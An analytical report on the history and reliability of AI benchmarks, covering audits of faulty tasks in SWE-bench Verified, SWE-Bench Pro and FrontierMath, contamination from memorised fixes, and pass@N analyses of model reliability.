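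Epoch AI's scores from before and after 12 February 2026 are also not directly comparable. On that date it rewrote its harness, raised the token limits and retested the main models, and their scores rose significantly. The harness blocks internet access and deletes any project history from after the issue, so that models can't look up the human fix.

### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision with an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

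In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. In one example from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A working solution that uses another name fails before the tests start.

In another 26 tasks, the tests covered more than the description asked for. For example, the developers of sympy, a mathematics library, had fixed three faults in one pull request. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three. The last seven tasks had various other problems.

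If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks fairly, and everything else is sound, the highest honest score is:

(500 − 82) / 500 = 418 / 500 = 83.6%

The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, applied the 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark. That would limit scores to about 41%, roughly half of what models were already scoring.

The figure of 83.6% is an estimate and could be too low or too high. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model could sometimes guess the right function name, so the true ceiling could be a little higher. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved them consistently, their tests must accept at least one solution, but some may also accept incorrect ones. *UTBoost* (2025) describes a system that wrote additional tests and found that 26 of the 500 Verified tasks had tests that were too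 weak. A model could gain up to 5 points from incorrect patches on such tasks.

### Why scores came so close to the ceiling

The record of 80.9% corresponds to about 404 solved tasks, which would be 97% of the 418 sound ones if none of the solved tasks were faulty. The simplest explanation is that the best models could solve nearly every fairly solvable task. But the audit also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model that scores 80% and gets 31 of its 400 passes from faulty tasks would have solved 369 of the 418 sound ones, or 88%. Its score would be about 6 points too high, and it would still have room to improve.

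Memory probably explains some of the 31. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 mentioned the setting in its written reasoning, along with the version of Django that introduced it. Django's public release notes contain this information, so the model could have learned it without seeing SWE-bench.

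OpenAI then looked for memorised tasks more systematically. It had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answer and could change its approach between turns. All three models reproduced details of some original fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.

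This shows that the fixes had reached the training data of models from three developers, but it is weaker evidence about the scores. OpenAI published a few of the most striking cases, but not the share of tasks that each model could recall. It also reported that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen before, without saying by how much.

Another possibility is that the audit overestimated the number of faulty tasks. Epoch AI had previously estimated that 5–10% of the tasks, or 25 to 50, were faulty, which would limit scores to 90–95%. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, Verified was saturated in early 2026 if OpenAI's count is right, but had only stagnated if Epoch AI's is. OpenAI examined the difficult tasks much more closely, so its count is the better estimate. But Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published its verdicts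 on individual tasks, so nobody else can check them.

The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may also have had a strategic motive, because contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. OpenAI did have something to gain from moving to a different test. But the first example of contamination it gave was its own model, and it had helped create Verified.

Anthropic continued to report scores on Verified. According to Ganhotra, it noted in a footnote to the Claude Opus 4.7 release notes that its memorisation checks had flagged some of the problems. To score well above 84%, a model must pass tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered unfair, so any such score needs an explanation.

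### SWE-Bench Pro: from 23% to 80% in eight months

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, its tasks come from a wider range of software, including consumer applications and business services. Scale AI took the public tasks from projects with licences that restrict how companies can reuse the code, hoping AI developers would leave them out of their training data. It also keeps a private set of tasks from start-ups' code. People rewrote the task descriptions, added lists of requirements and checked that the tests were relevant. The best models scored about 23% at launch, compared with over 70% on Verified at the time.

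On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made less than five months earlier.

For this audit, an automatic filter examined the tasks and the models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had them reviewed in two separate ways. AI agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers judged each task. The two reviews gave different totals:

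| | Agents with a researcher | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Ceiling if nobody can pass them fairly | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is weak tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Ceiling if every task with weak tests is passable | 76.7% | 75.4% |

The last row is the fairer comparison because weak tests raise scores by accepting incomplete solutions. The record of 80.3%, or 587 tasks, is above both figures in that row. So even on this more lenient count, the best model passed at least 26 tasks that the agents judged unfair, or 36 that the engineers judged unfair.

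Some of these may be lucky or well-informed guesses, since a strong model can infer some requirements from the surrounding code even if an engineer calls them unreasonable. Others may be memorised. In February 2026, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But when it released GPT-5.5 in April, it added a note to the model's Pro score saying that AI labs had seen evidence of memorisation.

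Part of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% may come from better harnesses, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher on Pro in Anthropic's own harness than in a standardised one. The reported scores do seem reproducible. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, runs the test independently. Its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS matched OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4 using OpenAI's harness. The match gives no evidence about contamination or faulty tasks, though, because those would affect both runs equally.

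The SWE-bench team has not posted a response to OpenAI's audit in the news section of its website. The team still lists Verified among its leaderboards, but it has also released tests with different designs. In CodeClash, from November 2025, models pursue a goal instead of completing a set task, and in ProgramBench, from May 2026, they write whole programs from scratch.

### Evidence that the models improved

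The faults and contamination cast much more doubt on the last part of the climb than on the rest. If memory added about 6 points to an 80% score, the remaining 74% or so would still be more than twice GPT-4o's 33.2%. GPT-4o may also have memorised some of the human fixes, which were public before OpenAI trained it. Later models may well have memorised more, because the tasks and discussions of them had spread across the web.

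For the earliest models, exposure to the projects made little difference. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before 2023 with newer ones, which the models were less likely to have seen. When given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, a gap that chance could easily explain. Later models would need a similar comparison, but the 500 Verified tasks are all too old for one.

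Private code offers a cleaner test. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from companies' unpublished code. Examples include calculating taxes correctly and moving customers to a new system. Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and harness, giving each combination eight attempts at each task. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts (38.8%).

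This is about half the best models' scores on Verified and Pro. The gap may reflect memorisation, harder tasks or both. With only ten tasks, the standard error is between 5 and 15 points, depending on how much the model's success varies between tasks. One round of results can't show a trend, but it does show that a leading model in September 2026 could sometimes repair complex software that it had almost certainly never seen. Claude 2 could rarely repair well-known public code even when it was given the right files.

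### Landmarks

| Version | Starting score | Halfway | Near ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set (October 2023) | 1.96%, Claude 2 | Not reached by April 2025, when the record was 33.83% | Not reached by April 2025 |
| Verified (August 2024) | 33.2%, GPT-4o in Agentless | By July 2025, when mini-SWE-agent scored 65% | Raw score of 90% not reached by February 2026, when the record was 80.9% |
| Pro, public tasks | 23.3% | Within eight months | 80.3% after eight months, above the estimated ceiling |

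The starting scores for the full set and Verified are reliable because the people who built each set measured them and described their methods. The April 2025 record for the full set is less certain because it comes from a blog post that quotes the leaderboard.

A model very likely reached 50% on Verified between August 2024 and July 2025, and probably well before July, since the 65% reached by then is far above the halfway mark. That is at most 11 months after the release of Verified and at most 21 months after the release of SWE-bench. The second figure combines two sets of tasks, so it describes the benchmark's history better than the models' progress. On the full set alone, the rise from 1.96% to 33.83% took 18 months and spanned Anthropic's Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

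The date when scores came near the maximum is very uncertain. If 82 tasks are faulty, 90% of the achievable maximum is a raw score of 75.2%, which the best models passed between August 2025 and February 2026. If Epoch AI's estimate of 25 to 50 faulty tasks is more accurate, the 90% threshold is between 81% and 85.5%, and the record of 80.9% had not quite reached it. For Pro, a ceiling of 70% puts the threshold at 63%, and the record of 80.3% is well above both. But a score above the ceiling is poor evidence that a model solved the tasks properly, so the eight-month rise on Pro should not count as reliable evidence that models came near the maximum.

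## FrontierMath: research-level problems, 2024 to 2026

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred original mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote to test AI models. Epoch AI released it in November 2024, when no model it tested could solve more than 2% of the problems. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems drawn from current research. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was solving all but one of the Tier 4 problems in the test.

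Part of that rise came from repairs to the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems, and the scores of unchanged models went up. Epoch AI also reports Tier 4 separately from Tiers 1–3, so the scores belong on four curves, one for each set before the repairs and one for each set after.

### The problems and their tiers

According to the launch announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), more than 60 mathematicians helped develop the benchmark, including winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Every problem had to be new and unpublished. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one.

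Tier 1 is roughly at the level of hard undergraduate problems and olympiad questions, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet QbitAI. Tier 2 is at the level of advanced graduate courses, and Tier 3 is close to the exploratory problems that PhD students meet early in their research. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of Tier 4. Each spent a few weeks on a research project and then condensed the result into one question whose answer a program can check.

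One of the published samples concerns a conjecture in number theory, Artin's primitive root conjecture. Dividing the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) by 5 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 3 and 1, which is every possible remainder except 0, so mathematicians call 2 a primitive root of 5. Dividing them by 7 leaves only 2, 4 and 1, so 2 is not a primitive root of 7. The conjecture implies that 2 is a primitive root of infinitely many primes, which nobody has proved. A program can't easily grade a proof written in ordinary language, so FrontierMath problems ask for a number or another exact object that is very hard to find without the relevant theory.

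### How a program checks the answers

A model works on each problem in many steps and can run Python code. It submits a short Python function that returns its answer, usually an integer or an algebraic expression. A program runs the function and marks the answer right or wrong. The model can use up to a million tokens per problem, and after 660,000 it has to answer in its next message. These rules are from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the page for the original version of the test.

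The answers are large numbers or complicated objects, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one. The chance floor is therefore about 0%, as on MATH. But the grading program gives full marks for a right answer without a proof, so a model can succeed by, for example, computing small cases, spotting a pattern and correctly assuming that it continues. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved only three of its problems across all attempts, and QbitAI reports that those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified.

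### Who owns the problems and who can see them

OpenAI commissioned, paid for and owns the 300 problems of Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains the terms. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI can read the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to about 50 randomly chosen problems.

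Epoch AI published these terms after criticism. Its contract barred it from naming OpenAI as the sponsor without permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before announcing its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have done so.

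Access could raise OpenAI's scores if the company trained a model on the problems, or if it chose training methods by how much they raised the score. Its models would then do better on FrontierMath than on new problems of equal difficulty. Nothing Epoch AI has published shows that OpenAI did either, but the terms are a reason to compare its models' scores on the problems it could see with their scores on the problems it could not.

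### Tiers 1–3: from under 2% to 50%

When FrontierMath launched, Besiroglu and colleagues tested six models on it, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None scored above 2%, though all of them could write and run code. The best models at the time scored over 90% on MATH. According to QbitAI, the mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would not be able to solve the hardest FrontierMath problems for several years.

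Six weeks later, OpenAI announced o3 with a score of about 25%. Epoch AI could not reproduce scores that high. The clearest comparison is for o3-mini, a smaller model that followed soon after. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of the problems with access to Python, while Epoch AI measured 11%.

Epoch AI, which took no part in OpenAI's tests, gives three possible reasons why its own runs scored lower. OpenAI may have used a better harness, used more inference compute, or tested on different problems. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

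The different problem sets can't explain the whole gap between OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini and Epoch AI's 11%. Epoch AI's score means that o3-mini solved about 32 of 290 problems. Even if all 32 were among OpenAI's 180, the score on that smaller set would be 18%, still 14 points below OpenAI's. So most of the gap probably came from the harness and the compute. In OpenAI's run, the model produced extremely long chains of reasoning, in which it often caught its own mistakes and started again. Customers had no way to make the model work for that long, so 32% is a fair measure of what OpenAI could get out of o3-mini but a poor measure of the product it sold.

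Epoch AI's own runs give a more consistent record:

| Model | Released | Score on Tiers 1–3 | Problems lost to technical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | early 2025 | 11% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | June 2025 | 10% | 21 of 290 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 38% | 10 of 290 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 50% | – |

The last column counts problems that Epoch AI marked wrong because the connection to Google's servers still failed after at least ten tries. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved all 21 of them, it would have scored about 17%, so the failures can't explain its gap with Gemini 3 Pro.

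A higher token limit might account for some of it. On 13 November 2025, five days before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI raised the limit from 100,000 tokens to the current one million because models were reaching the old limit more and more often. It then retested some of the best recent models. Low scores from before that date may be partly due to the old limit.

Some evidence suggests that the old limit did little to lower at least one strong model's score. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in Epoch AI's harness and six in OpenAI's web app, where the limit did not apply. But with so few problems solved, the two totals could match by chance, and the model did not solve the same six problems each time.

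### Tier 4: from three problems to 23

Tier 4 originally had 50 problems. Epoch AI published two of them as samples and tests models on the other 48, so each problem is worth 2.1 percentage points.

QbitAI reports a best score at launch of about 5%, while Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a question on a forecasting site, gives 6.25% for OpenAI's o4-mini on the day of the announcement. The two figures are at most one problem apart, since 6.25% is three problems out of 48 and two problems would be 4.2%.

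| Date | System | Score | Problems solved | How Epoch AI or others ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | 3 | Manifold's figure |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 | By hand in the web app, and in the harness |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 | Harness, with 3 technical failures |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 | By hand in the web app |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 | Epoch AI, before release |
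| 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 23 | System of several AI agents |

Some of the early gains are too small to mean much. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, which Epoch AI calls statistically insignificant. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 Pro is about as large as the standard error of 6 points that Epoch AI gives for Gemini 3 Pro. But the rise from three problems to 18 in eight months is much too large to be due to chance.

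The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website because of technical problems with the usual connection. The model solved four problems that no model had solved before. Mathematicians who read its solutions were mostly positive, though some found the explanations imprecise. In the same month, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, one in the grading program and the other in the question itself. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 Pro got both right, which raised its score by about four points.

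Web search is legitimate on FrontierMath because the problems are unpublished and mathematicians also look things up, but it can make a problem easier than its author intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve. The model seems to have found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

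The 48% in the last row depends heavily on the harness, Google's AI co-mathematician, which coordinates several AI agents on one problem. According to AgentWiki, an online encyclopedia about such systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% without it. The difference is about 14 problems, a larger gap than between any two consecutive record-setting models in the table. The 48% is therefore good evidence of what an elaborate system could do in 2026, but it isn't directly comparable to the scores of single models.

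### Scores on problems that OpenAI could not see

Epoch AI has compared OpenAI's results on the problems for which OpenAI has the solutions with its results on the rest. In Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI keeps the other 20 private. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all 290 problems but only 237 of the solutions.

| Model and set | OpenAI has the solutions | OpenAI does not have the solutions |
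|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, solved in either of two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Both OpenAI models did worse on the 28 Tier 4 problems that the company can see than on the rest, whereas memorising the answers should have made them do better. GPT-5.4 Pro's gap was 30 points, and a gap that large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

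This does not rule out a benefit, because the 20 private problems may be easier than the rest, which could hide a modest advantage on the others. The best check would be to test another company's model, which would also do better on the private problems if they were easier. Epoch AI's two reports do not include that comparison.

Tiers 1–3 offer a cleaner test because Epoch AI chose the withheld solutions at random. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The smaller group has only 53 problems, so the standard error of that gap is about 7.6 points, and the true difference could be zero or 20 points. Epoch AI reports that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant. Even the lower score, 42%, is more than 20 times the best result at launch, so access to the solutions can't explain most of the rise.

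The best evidence came from Anthropic, which had no access to the problems. In June 2026, its Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 of the corrected benchmark, ahead of OpenAI's models at the time.

### The audit of 2026

At launch, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from a second review of a random sample that about one FrontierMath problem in 20 had an error. They noted that other major benchmarks had similar error rates. FrontierMath's true rate turned out to be about eight times higher.

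QbitAI reports that OpenAI found more mistakes than expected while it was testing its models, and that Epoch AI then began its own audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 searched for suspicious problems, and mathematicians reviewed them. On 11 May 2026, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the organisation announced that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were right. It released the corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final counts:

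| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Such an error lowered scores on one public problem. The question contained a mistake, so the correct answer to the question as written differed from the one in the answer key. Several models gave that correct answer, 281718171540, and the grading program marked them wrong. Epoch AI fixed the question in January 2026.

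The mathematicians who checked the problems in 2024 probably missed so many errors because fully checking a research-level problem takes about as long as solving it. At launch, models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, so their disagreement with the answer key was almost no evidence that the key was wrong. By 2026, models could solve many of the problems, and a disagreement between several strong models and the key was a useful sign of a possible error.

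If auditors look mainly at problems where models disagree with the answer key, they will find errors that lowered models' scores but overlook wrong answers in the key that models happen to match. Such matches should be rare on FrontierMath, since a model is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong 12-digit number as the problem's author, but the corrected scores may still be very slightly too high.

### How much of the climb came from the correction

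Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board on the corrected version and that the ranking of models stayed similar, but it gave no before-and-after scores for individual models. GPT-5.5 reportedly scored 35% on the original Tier 4. It scored about 75% on the corrected set, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. If the first figure is right, the same model gained about 40 points.

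The counts of repaired problems give a rough check on whether that is possible. A score of 35% on 48 problems means 17 solved. Epoch AI removed seven problems and left 41 in the private test, so the same 17 solutions would be worth more:

17 / 41 = 41%

Epoch AI also corrected at most 12 of the 41. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 because of the errors and then solved every one after the repair, its score would be:

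(17 + 12) / 41 = 71%

So the correction could explain up to 36 of the 40 points. A score of 75% is about 31 problems, two more than the correction could explain. Chance differences between runs or a different effort setting could easily account for those two. The reported jump is therefore believable, but only if GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the repaired problems.

With GPT-5.5 as the link between the two versions, the rise on Tier 4 splits into three parts:

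| Period | Change in score | Points |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 to GPT-5.5, original problems | 6% to 35% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 on the original and corrected problems | 35% to 75% | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, corrected problems | 75% to 98% | 23 |

By this count, about 40 of the 92 points, or 43%, came from the change of test. Earlier models could do much more than their scores on the original test showed, so this doesn't mean that the September 2026 scores were 40 points too high.

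If the errors made all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems impossible to pass, a perfect solver could have solved only 29 of the original 48, or about 60%. On that assumption, o4-mini solved three of the 29 sound problems (10%), GPT-5 Pro six (21%), GPT-5.2 Pro 15 (52%) and GPT-5.4 Pro 18 (62%). By this measure, models passed 50% in January 2026, five months before the correction made it visible. The published scores look nearly flat and then jump, but the models probably improved fairly steadily.

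These rescaled scores are upper estimates, because models could probably still pass some of the faulty problems. Results on Tiers 1–3 hint at this. If every faulty problem there had been impossible to pass, the maximum score would have been 172/300 = 57%. Epoch AI had found by October 2025 that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once across all runs of all models. To reach that figure without matching the answer key on any faulty problem, models would have had to solve every sound problem in Tiers 1–3 by then, which is hard to believe.

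The same uncertainty makes it hard to say how much models improved on Tiers 1–3 in the spring of 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% in March would be 87% of the most pessimistic ceiling, equal to Claude Fable 5's score on the corrected problems in June. But if many faulty problems were passable, Fable 5 was much better. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* records that Epoch AI has since retested a selection of older models on the corrected version. Those new scores are the better basis for comparing models from before and after June 2026.

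The Decoder compares Fable 5's 88% with a score of under 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 on Tier 4, but does not say which version of the benchmark the lower score came from. If it was the original, part of that rise of more than 78 points also came from the correction.

### From Claude Fable 5 to saturation

Epoch AI tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 in its standard harness at maximum effort. Fable 5 scored 88% on the 41 private problems, solving 36. QbitAI later reported scores of 90.2% for Fable 5, or 37 problems, and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next model after GPT-5.5, or 34 problems.

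GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of 41, in Epoch AI's test, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. LLM Reference dates the run to 30 August 2026 and lists it at medium effort, the setting at which Astra scored highest. Picking the best of several settings slightly inflates a score, but Astra missed only one problem, worth 2.4 points.

In September 2026 Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. According to QbitAI, it did so because AI models had solved every problem in the set at least once, across all models and attempts. Astra had solved the last one, written by Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University. Pantone said that earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. This is one mathematician's view of one solution, but it bears on the worry that models get the right answers without doing the mathematics.

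Epoch AI's reason differs from Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation, which requires the top models to be statistically indistinguishable. In September, Tier 4 could still separate some of them. Astra's lead of nearly 15 points over GPT-5.6 Sol was about 2.3 times its standard error. By QbitAI's figures, Astra led Fable 5 by only three problems, a gap that chance could explain.

The top score soon reached 100%, according to LLM Reference, which lists that entry above Astra's and puts Claude Opus 5.5, tested by Epoch AI on 22 September, in third place. A copy of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page saved on 17 November shows no revision after June, so the problems had not changed and scores from June onwards can be plotted on one curve.

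Mathematicians also used AI more over the same period. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of that increase may come from changes in what mathematicians choose to acknowledge. Unsolved problems are still far harder for models than those in FrontierMath, and Astra solved only 3% of the open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom collected in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

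### Landmarks

| Set | Starting score | Halfway | Near ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, original (November 2024) | Under 2%, six models | March 2026: GPT-5.4 Pro, 50% | Not reached |
| **Break: corrected problems, June 2026** | | | |
| Tiers 1–3, corrected | 87%, Claude Fable 5 | Passed at release | Not reached by June 2026 |
| Tier 4, original (July 2025) | About 5% or 6%, o4-mini | Not reached; best score 48% | Not reached |
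| **Break: corrected problems, June 2026** | | | |
| Tier 4, corrected | 88%, Claude Fable 5 | Passed at release | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, 97.6% |

Epoch AI measured all of these scores except o4-mini's, which comes from Manifold, and the 48%, which comes from AgentWiki.

On the original Tiers 1–3, the best score took 16 months to rise from under 2% to 50%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% by solving 145 of 290 problems, so one fewer would have left it short. Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version, about nine problems short of 90%. GPT-6 Astra has very probably passed 90% on Tiers 1–3, since it solved more of the harder Tier 4 than Fable 5 did.

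Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 fourteen months after the first scores, but on a corrected version of the test. No system reached 50% on the original version, and several models were already above 50% on the corrected version when Epoch AI released its scores. The published scores therefore don't show when a model first reached 50%. If only the sound problems are counted, GPT-5.2 Pro reached it in about January 2026, six months after Tier 4 launched. The date would be somewhat later if some of the faulty problems were passable.

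## From solving a task once to solving it every time

A benchmark score can rise because models solve new tasks or because they solve old ones more often, and the published percentage doesn't show which. The best score on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 rose from 29% in October 2025 to 50% in March 2026. The newer model may have solved harder problems, or it may have been more reliable on problems that earlier models could sometimes solve.

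If a model solves a problem once in 30 attempts, the problem is within its ability, and a later model will probably solve it more often. A problem that no model has ever solved provides no such basis for a forecast.

### Counting tasks solved at least once

Testers can separate the two with pass@N, the share of tasks solved at least once in N attempts. If the model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, it fails all N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, so:

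pass@N = the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over all tasks

With N = 1, pass@N is the ordinary expected score. As N grows, it approaches the share of tasks that the model can solve at all. A model that always solves the same 5% of tasks and fails the rest has a pass@32 of 5%, while a model with a 5% chance of solving each task has a pass@32 of 81%.

The measure only works on tests where random guessing scores about 0%. On a four-option test like GPQA, random guessing has a 94% chance of answering a given question correctly at least once in ten attempts.

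A high pass@N is also of limited use to someone who doesn't know the answer, because somebody still has to pick out the correct attempt. Majority voting often failed to do this for Minerva on MATH.

### 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3, each with ten times the usual token budget. A software bug set the model to medium effort instead of high, but this probably changed little, since GPT-5 with the usual budget scored 25% at medium and 27% at high.

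| Attempts per problem (N) | Problems solved at least once | Pass@N | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

The first doubling of runs raised GPT-5's pass@N by 5.4 points, and each later doubling added about a point less than the one before. Earlier experiments had suggested that pass@N rises in proportion to the logarithm of N, so that every doubling adds the same amount. At a constant 5.4 points per doubling, GPT-5 would have solved practically every problem at least once after 13 doublings, or 8,192 runs. Epoch AI estimated that going to 64 runs would add only another half a point and that GPT-5's pass@N would level off below 50%.

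The first two rows also suggest how consistent GPT-5 was. One run solved 85 problems and two runs together solved 101, so about 69 problems were solved in both runs (85 + 85 − 101), assuming that the table gives averages over the runs, as the smooth curve suggests. GPT-5 therefore repeated about 81% of its successes. With the same 29% chance on every problem, two runs would have shared only about 25.

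GPT-5 Pro was less consistent on the harder Tier 4. In two runs for Epoch AI, it solved six problems each time, but only four were the same.

### What all the models could solve together

Epoch AI then pooled GPT-5's runs with 95 runs of other models. Together, the 127 runs solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once.

The models mostly solved the same problems. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, such as the GPT-5 runs and the o4-mini runs, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved by at least two groups. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other run solved. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web. It solved 14 problems that nothing else solved, and its pass@N rose from 27% with one run to 49% with 16.

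To check whether many more attempts would help, Epoch AI randomly chose ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them. If GPT-5 had a 3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail 100 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so its chance on most of the ten was probably below 3%.

Ten is a small sample of the 125 unsolved problems, though. Even if 100 more attempts could have solved a quarter of the 125, a random sample of ten would have included none of that quarter about 6% of the time. The result therefore makes a large number of solvable problems unlikely, but there could still be perhaps 30.

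Epoch AI guessed that endless reruns of all these models would solve less than 70% of the problems. It allowed for errors in up to 10% of the benchmark, which left about 20% that were too hard for the models of the time. The 2026 audit found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. Many of the 125 unsolved problems, and probably several of the ten that GPT-5 retried, therefore had a wrong answer key or a faulty question, so more attempts would not have helped.

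### How much of the 2026 gain was reliability?

Epoch AI expected a model to score about 70% for the first time in the first half of 2026, and suggested checking which problems the extra points came from. The gain would be one of reliability if they came entirely from problems that some model had solved before, but a real advance in ability if many came from problems that no model had ever solved. Counting the newly solved problems exactly requires results for each problem, but the published totals set some limits on the number.

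In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 145 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, 60 more than GPT-5 had solved in a single run. Those 60 could all be problems that models had solved before, because by October 2025 models had already solved 80 problems beyond the 85 from a typical GPT-5 run. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in a single run in November 2025, close to the 39% that GPT-5 needed four runs to reach, and GPT-5.4 Pro's single-run score of 50% was above GPT-5's total for 32 runs. These results are consistent with newer models solving the same problems more reliably, but they don't prove it, since GPT-5.4 Pro may have solved a different set of problems.

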